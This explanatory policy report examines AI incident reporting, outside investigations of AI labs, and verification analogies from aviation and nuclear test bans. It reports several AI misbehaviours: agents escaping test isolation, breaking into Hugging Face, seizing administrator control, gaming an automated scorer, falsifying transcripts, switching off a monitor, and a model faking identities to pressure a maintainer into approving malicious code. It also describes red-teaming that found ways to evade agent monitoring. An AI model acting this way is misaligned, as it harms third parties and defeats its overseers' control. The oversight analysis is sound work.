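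European law has a similar gap. In another incident, OpenAI's agents took over a German programming site and posted more than 18,000 messages, according to the OECD. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026), an article for a training company, argues that this was not serious enough for the AI Act to require companies to report it.

The reporting deadlines would not have helped much in the Philadelphia case either. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident, so even if the law had covered the false tip, Anthropic could have reported it about ten weeks after the event and still met the deadline.

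Under all three laws, reports go to officials, who will release little about individual cases. That may be enough for a government that wants to act alone. It helps companies coordinate much less, because a confidential report from Alder gives Birch no reason to believe that Alder is worried.

### Powers to demand information

Regulators can also ask for evidence that no reporting law covers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigates unfair and deceptive business practices, and can demand documents, written answers and testimony. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a court to enforce the demand. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the FTC also demanded testimony from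 Anthropic executives later in October.

The European Commission can demand information from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026) said that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act's exemption for research covers such tests. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

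Officials can use these powers to ask about near misses, because they don't have to show that anyone died or that a model met a legal definition. But they have to know enough to ask. Both regulators sent their demands after OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly admitted to serious incidents, and might never have asked a company that kept quiet. The FTC is also looking for broken promises to consumers, so it may not ask about a danger that the company never made promises about. It generally keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case.

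### How aviation protects people who report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 with a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which could not punish them, took over the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

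1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member describes what went wrong and gives a name and contact details.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the person with questions. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert whoever can fix it.
3. They remove the identifying details and send the person's name back on a time-stamped slip, which serves as proof of the report. NASA keeps no copy of the name.
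4. They add many of the anonymous reports to a public database.

The FAA cannot use these reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on to the authorities. The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46* gives pilots a further incentive to report. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence as long as the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, and the pilot had a clean record for the previous five years.

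An AI incident reporting system could, like aviation's, keep the body that receives reports separate from the one that punishes. A government institute with technical staff and no power to fine could take NASA's role, and the protection from punishment could still exclude cases of serious harm.

The protection itself is harder to copy, because the FAA can promise pilots that they will keep their licences and AI engineers don't have licences. They are more likely to fear losing their jobs or shares, or being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but it doesn't cover reports of most near misses.

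Anonymity also protects reporters less in a small industry. NASA receives around 100,000 aviation safety reports a year, and thousands of crews could have written one about a missed altitude over Ohio. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and perhaps a dozen people have seen a particular log. Removing an engineer's name from a report would not hide her identity from her manager, and the technical details might identify the company.

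Pilots also tend to know when they have had a narrow escape, but nobody at Anthropic seems to have noticed the false tip for two months, so nobody could report it during that time. Describing a confusing approach chart helps other pilots, but describing how a model got out of its test environment could help somebody who wants to attack one.

### Does compulsory reporting make companies less candid?

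In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less with each other if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It would have companies report most near misses through voluntary channels. It also warns that broad definitions would bury serious reports among trivial ones, and that short deadlines would produce unreliable reports.

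The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in narrow rules. But McGregor, who helps run the AIID, notes that companies need to catalogue their failures to make better products, and that a lawyer suing one of them could use the catalogue as evidence.

Evidence from aviation suggests that punishment discourages candour more than a duty to report does. American airlines must notify investigators of accidents immediately, and this has not stopped pilots from reporting lesser events to NASA. A more direct test came in 2001, when Denmark required air traffic controllers to report safety problems and promised them confidentiality and protection from punishment. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg, of the Danish air traffic control service, wrote in 2003 that reports rose from 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the year after. Denmark is one small country,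 and the duty and the protection began together, so their effects can't be separated. But the increase makes it hard to argue that a duty to report must reduce candour.

The European code partly addresses the complaint about deadlines. Developers following it submit a short first report, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Requiring all frontier developers to report incidents would also reduce the disadvantage of reporting first, because a developer's rivals would have to report too.

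A duty to report incidents could discourage companies from looking for them. Anthropic might have reviewed fewer than 141,000 test runs if each break-in it found had carried a risk of fines or lawsuits. California makes large developers publish how they identify critical safety incidents, but it doesn't set a minimum share of logs that a company must check, and neither do the EU or New York.

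## How outside investigators examine AI companies

Even when a law requires AI companies to report incidents, the companies themselves find and describe them. Outside investigators can check those descriptions and look for what a company missed. But most investigators get access only when a company invites them, and the company decides how much of the evidence they may publish.

### Three accounts of the Hugging Face attack

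In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents taking the tests were supposed to work alone and offline, but many of them found a way to leave each other messages and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI published its first account on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. It identified the attackers as OpenAI's own models, which outsiders would have struggled to establish. OpenAI later published a detailed history in a technical report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on 26 August on behalf of METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. All three accounts agree on whose models attacked, but the two longer ones cover different aspects of the incident.

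| Question | OpenAI's technical report | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which models attacked? | GPT-5.6 Sol and, mainly, a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release | The same two |
| When did agents start leaving messages? | During training in May, then in a new way on 8 July | On 8 July; the training runs were out of scope |
| How big was the attack? | Agents got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and copied four private code repositories | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack |
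| What were they after? | Material that would help them solve their tests | Mainly clues to how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it |
| Did OpenAI miss warnings? | Yes, in May, June and early July | Out of scope |
| How did OpenAI find out and respond? | It noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day | Out of scope |

The reports differ most over the agents' motive. An agent looking for answers is still trying to pass its test, whereas one studying the scorer is trying to get a pass it hasn't earned. Many of the agents' tests were accidentally impossible to pass, and Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents knew this, so answers would have been of little use to them. The reports may differ partly in emphasis, because OpenAI also discusses reward hacking, in which a model games its scoring. But someone who remembered only the search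 for useful material might think that hiding the answers better would fix the problem.

OpenAI is the only source for the facts that embarrass it most. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to a hacking test but advised that the test need not stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the new message board appeared the next day.

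A company has little reason to invent a history like this, so it is probably true. OpenAI's explanation deserves more caution. It wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the messages, which a company would want people to believe whether or not it was true. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its key findings, but it had excluded its own response from the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation.

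The agreement between the two reports is also weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI drew on the outside investigation when it wrote its report, and the investigators worked from OpenAI's logs. Only Hugging Face's evidence was fully separate, and it could confirm the break-in but not what the agents had been thinking.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on its premises at the end of July. After they sent the company private reports pointing out gaps in the data, it invited them back for two days in early August and two more in the middle of the month.

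The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents at work. The transcripts included the raw chain of thought, the running notes a model writes while it works on a problem. The agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. The investigators also asked OpenAI's staff questions.

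If the investigators had stopped after two days, they might have misunderstood how the agents organised themselves. A recurring word in the messages had looked like the name of a phase in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, the investigators learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to hundreds of others.

There was more material than anyone could have read in the time available, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data was also missing a small fraction of the relevant activity. The figures of 1,200 and 700 agents are therefore estimates. The reasons agents gave for joining are easier to check, because the report quotes them. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway to help the group.

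OpenAI chose the period investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigation covered seven agreed questions. It left out the training incidents in May, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems by agents, and the company's planned repairs. The findings include a good deal about how the agents behaved, but hardly anything about why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue.

In a separate exercise by METR and Redwood, two researchers spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its agents, as it stood on and before 21 July. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified this.

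OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the August report, except an outline of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed the investigators to quote 30 passages of raw chain of thought. Their private report quoted more than 100, and they paraphrased some of the others in the August report. They wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

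OpenAI could redact text, and it also commented on the draft, which led the investigators to make corrections and change some of the emphasis and tone. The investigators admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this worry affected some of their drafting decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't know how a blunter draft would have differed.

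### A weak argument for a conclusion METR accepted

In May, three months before the Hugging Face report, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported this conclusion.

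Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had focused mainly on full automation, but METR pointed out that a model could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, well before it replaced the researchers.

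METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. Opus 4.6 was on the market, so thousands of people had had a chance to notice. A lack of reports would be much weaker evidence for a model that only Anthropic's staff could use.

The review therefore gives readers good reason to distrust Anthropic's argument, but no reason to think the model was dangerous. Readers can follow most of the criticisms without special access because they are about reasoning. They will find it harder to judge how much private evidence contributed to METR's view. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had shared a confidential supplement that included an internal review of the risk report and some results from monitoring for faster research.

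METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as METR first received it and another that accounted for corrections Anthropic was expected to make. It sensibly recommended the first, since readers would learn less from the second version alone about how carefully Anthropic had argued before anyone outside checked its work.

### The redacted report of November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a much bigger project, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI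 use.

The investigators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the team was not unanimous. The team worked from records and interviews, and it neither tried the unreleased models nor asked to.

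Readers can see part of the basis for this. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer.

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could tell readers about the redactions and list roughly what was removed. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more serious, because a second reader might well have reached a different conclusion from METR's, whereas they would probably have agreed if the evidence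 had been clear.

METR's estimate that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration shows the difficulty. Tadepalli (2026) argued in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the true share was below half. In his model, progress is proportional to research labour, human or AI, to the power of 0.55, multiplied by the computing power available for experiments to the power of 0.45. Doubling both therefore doubles progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by about 46%. A company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to buy them more computing power, so some of the speed-up that METR credited to AI might come from the extra computing power.

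Part of this disagreement is about whether machines bought because of AI should count as an effect of AI. The rest is about quantities that Anthropic can look up but outsiders have to estimate, and neither METR nor Tadepalli can win the argument in public without those figures.

The figures matter because one of Anthropic's commitments depends on them. Its safety policy sets a threshold for when AI is dramatically accelerating progress. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra had not seen the unredacted report, but concluded from the public one that Anthropic had already met it.

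She may be right, but the doubling METR found does not settle the question. The policy refers to Anthropic's fastest earlier pace, while METR compared the current pace with a single period, which may have been unusually slow for the company. The threshold is also in the middle of a range from 1.3 to 3. An if-then commitment is hard to enforce when the evidence on whether its condition has been met is this uncertain and outsiders can see only part of it.

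Anthropic's August risk report had raised a similar problem. In the public version, Anthropic described the acceleration as "not yet" a factor of two. Brinsa recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it said that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate, but readers could easily have concluded that the threshold was some way off. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

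The November report shows that outsiders with unusual access believed that progress had sped up, and the published scores also suggest this. Readers have to take the size of the speedup, and AI's share of it, largely on trust. A committee of the British Parliament had to do the same. Its chair asked Anthropic about the redactions in late November, and White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

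### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Cotra argued in September, before METR finished its work at Anthropic, that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She questioned whether there is much for an auditor to verify, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and companies' claims about the danger are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. She wanted investigators to work more like scientists, testing hypotheses and producing evidence. Readers would still have to trust investigators not to lie, but could decide for themselves what the evidence meant.

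Cotra's first reason is that publication creates common knowledge among companies. A developer that reads exactly how a rival monitors its agents can try the same method and see whether it works. Competitors find it legally and socially awkward to exchange such details in private, so they learn about each other mainly from what they publish. She has spoken to researchers who study rivals' safety reports for this purpose and find too little detail in them.

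This argument is partly about know-how, which could in principle be shared privately. Publication would also let companies in Alder and Birch's position see what their rivals have learned.

Second, publication lets outsiders take part. Independent scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they would gain much less than a company's employees from going faster. Cotra expects that standards would strike a different balance between speed and safety if these scientists helped write them. Tadepalli's challenge to the 80% figure is a small example of what outsiders can contribute even when much of the evidence is missing.

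Publishing documents alone would not put outsiders on equal terms. The METR and Redwood investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, mostly because there was so much to analyse. A university group that downloaded the same 1,300 transcripts could check individual quotations, but probably could not afford to repeat the whole analysis. It would also need the investigators' instructions to their AI agents, but Cotra acknowledges that she and her colleagues did not publish their prompts or code.

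Third, when investigators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can catch their mistakes. If they deliver only a verdict, nobody can tell whether they did good work, and a company can benefit from choosing a friendly evaluator. Publication matters for the same reasons in the rest of science, but it matters more here because so few people have had the access needed to contradict an evaluator.

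Even in the published evidence, someone had to choose thirty passages of raw reasoning to represent more than a thousand transcripts, and a careless or biased investigator could choose badly. Because Cotra works for METR, which would gain influence if companies had to show evaluators more, there is also reason to test her argument against the companies' reasons for secrecy.

### Trade secrets, hazards and candour

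Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety evidence private. Some of it could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

The commercial reason for redactions was bound to matter more in November than in August. The Hugging Face investigation was about a failure, and few rivals could profit from learning how OpenAI's agents had escaped. But a competitor could use evidence about why Anthropic's research had sped up to speed up its own. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on this ground, while accepting that they made METR's work harder to check.

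People who want AI development to slow down have reason to take the case for the redactions seriously. If the redacted details would have made every other developer faster, publishing them might have increased the danger that METR was trying to measure. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted. The argument is stronger for hiding methods than for hiding results, because a rival that learns research has sped up by a factor of 1.97 learns that the speedup is possible but not how to achieve it.

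The danger of publishing details of a security flaw is often temporary. OpenAI told the maker of the compromised software about one vulnerability on 6 July, and a description of the flaw is far less useful to attackers once customers have installed a fix. Investigators can delay publication in such cases. Instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous, however, so some evidence should probably remain confidential permanently.

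Confidentiality can also get investigators more evidence. Suppose a company would show an investigator 100 documents if it could keep 70 of them secret, but only 20 if it had to publish every document it showed. With confidentiality, the investigator sees five times as many documents, and the public sees 30 instead of 20. The public might still be worse off if the company chose the 30 most flattering documents to publish. METR's right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material partly protects against this.

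Another option would be to let a second team examine the same confidential information and reach its own conclusion. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face. If two teams with different backgrounds independently estimated the acceleration at about a factor of two, readers would have a much better reason to believe it, even without seeing the evidence themselves.

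### How independent the investigators are

METR took no payment from OpenAI or Anthropic for these investigations, but it accepted free credits for their models, which it used mainly for research and data analysis. Free credits are less worrying than a fee because METR can't pay salaries with them. However, a company can still make an investigation easier or harder by giving more or fewer credits.

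Access to the companies is a bigger problem. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed this and said that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. The WHO faced much the same difficulty with China in January 2020.

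The companies' rights over publication have varied.

| METR's work | What the company could do | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | Remove non-public information, but not the outline of scope and terms | Some quotations and figures; nothing else important beyond what the report notes |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Veto publication or remove any part | Nothing |
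| Acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Remove non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the power to suppress the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it came out uncut. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also reported no important redactions apart from those it noted. The terms of a contract are therefore a poor guide to how much a company will actually remove. But when companies can veto publication, readers see only the reviews that were allowed to appear and can't tell how many, if any, were blocked.

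People also move between evaluators and developers. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team had been discussing a job at Anthropic, which they were offered and turned down. A colleague without that conflict checked the work. Almost everyone who learns to evaluate frontier models works at some point with the companies that build them, so a ban on hiring would shrink an already small pool of investigators. A waiting period before evaluators could join a company they had investigated would shrink it less.

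In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) thinks the ties are too close for any such rule to help. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

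The point about authority is hard to answer, but the one about friendliness fits the record less well. METR told readers in May that Anthropic had argued badly, and in November that the company had removed most of the best evidence. These criticisms are more convincing than METR's agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive was already calling for a slowdown because AI was accelerating research, and White's letter cites METR's findings in support of his proposals. A report that supports what the company wants people to believe needs more evidence, and this one had the most redactions.

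Friendship and a shared outlook can also bias an evaluator in opposite directions. An evaluator with friends at Anthropic may be too gentle about the company's conduct, while one who has worried for years about losing control of AI may be too quick to see signs of it in a transcript. Karpf's complaint about the AI safety community concerned the second bias, and someone who agrees with him will want investigators from outside that community, however little money its members take.

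### Government institutes and accident investigators

Governments have their own technical evaluators. Britain founded the body now called the AI Security Institute in 2023, and the United States set up a similar institute that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In late 2024 the two jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published some of their findings. Governments pay the institutes' staff, and officials can contribute classified knowledge about weapons or foreign hackers that METR lacks.

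But both governments set up their institutes without the European Commission's legal power to demand access to a model. The institutes have depended on agreements with companies, as METR does, and must protect what companies tell them in confidence. They also answer to ministers or a president who may want to attract AI investment.

An institute that tests models may also be involved in the incidents it investigates. Anthropic disclosed that during a test by the British institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. That may well be right, but the institute was investigating its own test.

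The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, became fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975. Otherwise, it might have had to criticise its own parent department, which includes the aviation regulator. The NTSB works out what caused an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft.

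| | METR | British and US institutes | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| How investigators get in | The company invites them | Mostly by agreement with the company | The law lets them enter, inspect records and issue subpoenas |
| Who sets the scope | The company and METR | The company and the institute | The board |
| Who controls the report | METR writes it; the company can redact it | The institute, within its agreements | The board, within legal limits on disclosure |
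| What they can order a company to do | Nothing | Nothing | Hand over evidence, but not change its product |

The NTSB also must handle trade secrets and expertise that only a manufacturer has. It invites manufacturers and airlines to contribute engineers, but not lawyers, to an investigation, and it alone decides the probable cause. In 2024 it restricted Boeing's access to information about a door panel that had blown off an airliner in flight, after Boeing discussed the investigation with reporters. Federal law protects trade secrets but lets the board disclose them when public safety requires it, normally after giving the company a chance to comment. People suing over a crash can't use the board's report as evidence, which gives companies one less reason to withhold facts.

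An AI board with the same powers could have asked OpenAI why its staff let the hacking test continue on 27 June, and who decided to restart testing on 7 July. It could have read the messages those employees sent each other. OpenAI would have had no right to exclude its own response from the investigation.

Legal powers can't recover evidence that nobody recorded. Boeing had no record of the work in which somebody removed the panel and left out the bolts that held it in place, so the board had to reconstruct what happened from interviews and photographs. An AI board would also need to hear about an incident before it could investigate, and it would find out about an aircraft crash much more easily than about a model that had switched off its monitor for eleven minutes. A law also doesn't guarantee independence from politicians. In May 2025 President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chairman,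 Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

### The bills before Congress

Anthropic and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. A company that makes such a pledge can still choose its evaluator and end the arrangement.

Three proposals in Congress would give the government a stronger position, though none was law as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared the three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

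Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let officials stop a dangerous model, but it would set no binding federal safety standards for developers to follow beforehand. Much would therefore depend on the evaluations and on how well officials could defend them.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government to approve an advanced model before its release, which would let officials see test results before the public was exposed to the model. But an approval rule alone would not have stopped the model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release it. Evaluations under the act would also have to cover models in internal use.

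The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the arrangement that Amodei proposed in September, except that the evaluators inside AI companies would work for the government. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, such as breaking into another company, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. An official stationed at OpenAI might have seen the June alarm the day it sounded, without waiting for a company to decide to tell outsiders.

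Liability could discourage this openness. An employee who knows that a victim may sue has reason to write down less and to tell on-site officials less. The law protects NTSB reports from use in lawsuits for much the same reason, and an AI law could similarly separate safety findings from claims for damages.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it this month, government evaluators might not start work inside the companies until mid-2028.

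## How rival companies and states build a common picture

Parties that distrust each other's reports can sometimes agree on a measurement instead. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1988, after arguing for years about the size of Soviet nuclear tests.

### The dispute over 150 kilotons

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Neither ratified it at the time, but both said they would respect the limit from 1976. American analysts could not visit Soviet tests, so they estimated the size of each explosion from seismic waves recorded in other countries. Some estimates came out well above 150 kilotons, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit.

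The analysts had learned to estimate a bomb's yield from its seismic waves mostly by studying tests in Nevada, where they knew the true yields. Hot, partly molten rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of a wave's energy. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that absorbs much less, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal there.

Seismic magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so a small bias in magnitude causes a large error in estimated yield. A tenfold increase in yield adds roughly 0.8 to the magnitude. If the rock in Kazakhstan adds 0.4 to every reading, an analyst who uses the Nevada formula uncorrected will overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.4/0.8), or about 3.2, and a legal 150-kiloton test will look like one of about 470 kilotons.

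American analysts applied a correction but disagreed about its size. The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden argued in 1982 that the official correction was too small and that the Soviet Union was keeping to the limit. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit. But the correction depended on the rock under Semipalatinsk, which Americans could not examine freely. The dispute was also political, since doubts about verification helped officials who opposed a complete test ban, and many of the seismologists wanted one.

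In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install seismometers near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. Private scientists therefore got there before the American government did. The Soviet authorities made them switch off their instruments during nuclear tests, but the recordings still supported the view that the rock carried seismic waves efficiently.

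The two governments then ran the Joint Verification Experiment.

1. Soviet scientists brought their equipment to a test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists took theirs to one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.
2. The visitors lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the rate at which the cable got shorter gave the yield. The hole was several metres from the bomb, so the measurement revealed little about the bomb's design.
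3. Both countries recorded the same explosions on distant seismometers.
4. Each gave the other the yields of five earlier tests at its site.

Scientists could now compare yields with seismic readings from Kazakhstan instead of relying on the Nevada formula. In 1989 Sykes and Göran Ekström reported that seismic estimates of the Semipalatinsk explosion agreed closely with the cable measurements. The Soviet Union could have lied about the five earlier yields, but false figures would have had to fit seismic records that other countries already held. In 1990 the governments added detailed verification rules to the treaty, and the US Senate approved it 98 to 0.

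The Soviet Union had probably respected the limit for twelve years before the joint measurements, while American officials accused it of cheating. The trusted measurement made ratification possible, but the restraint came first. (Both countries did have rough seismic estimates of each other's tests throughout, so neither was relying on promises alone.)

### A monitoring network that many states can check

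The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size. Its monitoring network is planned to have 337 facilities around the world, most of which are running. Seismometers detect underground explosions, underwater microphones pick up sound in the oceans, other sensors detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and filters collect radioactive particles.

The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which passes on the raw recordings and its own analysis to the states that have signed the treaty. The centre does not decide whether an event was a nuclear test. A government that distrusts the analysis can do its own and compare the recordings with those from thousands of seismometers that universities and governments run separately. A falsified recording from one station would conflict with the others.

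This openness also lets outsiders correct a powerful government. In August 1997 American officials suspected that Russia had tested a nuclear bomb at its test site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists used data from several countries to place the seismic event under the sea, about 130 kilometres from the site, and a panel advising the CIA later agreed that Russia had not conducted a nuclear test at the site.

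The network works even though the treaty is not in force. Nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so or have withdrawn their ratification, including the United States, China and Russia. States can therefore build a shared channel before they reach a binding agreement. The network is less useful for detecting extremely small explosions. An American intelligence chief said in 2019 that Russia was probably conducting such tests, but the seismic data could not confirm or rule this out.

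### Why AI has no seismic wave

A large explosion sends out waves that nobody can keep within a country's borders, so other states can detect it. Training an AI model produces no comparable signal, and a developer can keep the finished model on its own computers.

Outsiders can photograph data centres from satellites, estimate their electricity use and count chip sales. These methods help them estimate computing power, but they can still badly misjudge the capability it produces. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), outsiders had long overestimated the computing power that the biggest models needed.

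California's incident-reporting law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, so a model can be among the most capable in the world and still fall below it. As training methods improve, developers will need less computing power for the same capability, and any fixed threshold will miss more of the models it was meant to cover.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more direct measure in November 2026. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a document, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model gives a probability to each possible next token. Pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

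A model that always gave the right token a probability of one-half would have a loss of 0.69. Its perplexity, the same measurement on another scale, would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of successive OpenAI models and argued that developers should use loss to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. That drawback for OpenAI makes the disclosure more credible than an ordinary announcement, but nobody outside the company had measured the losses.

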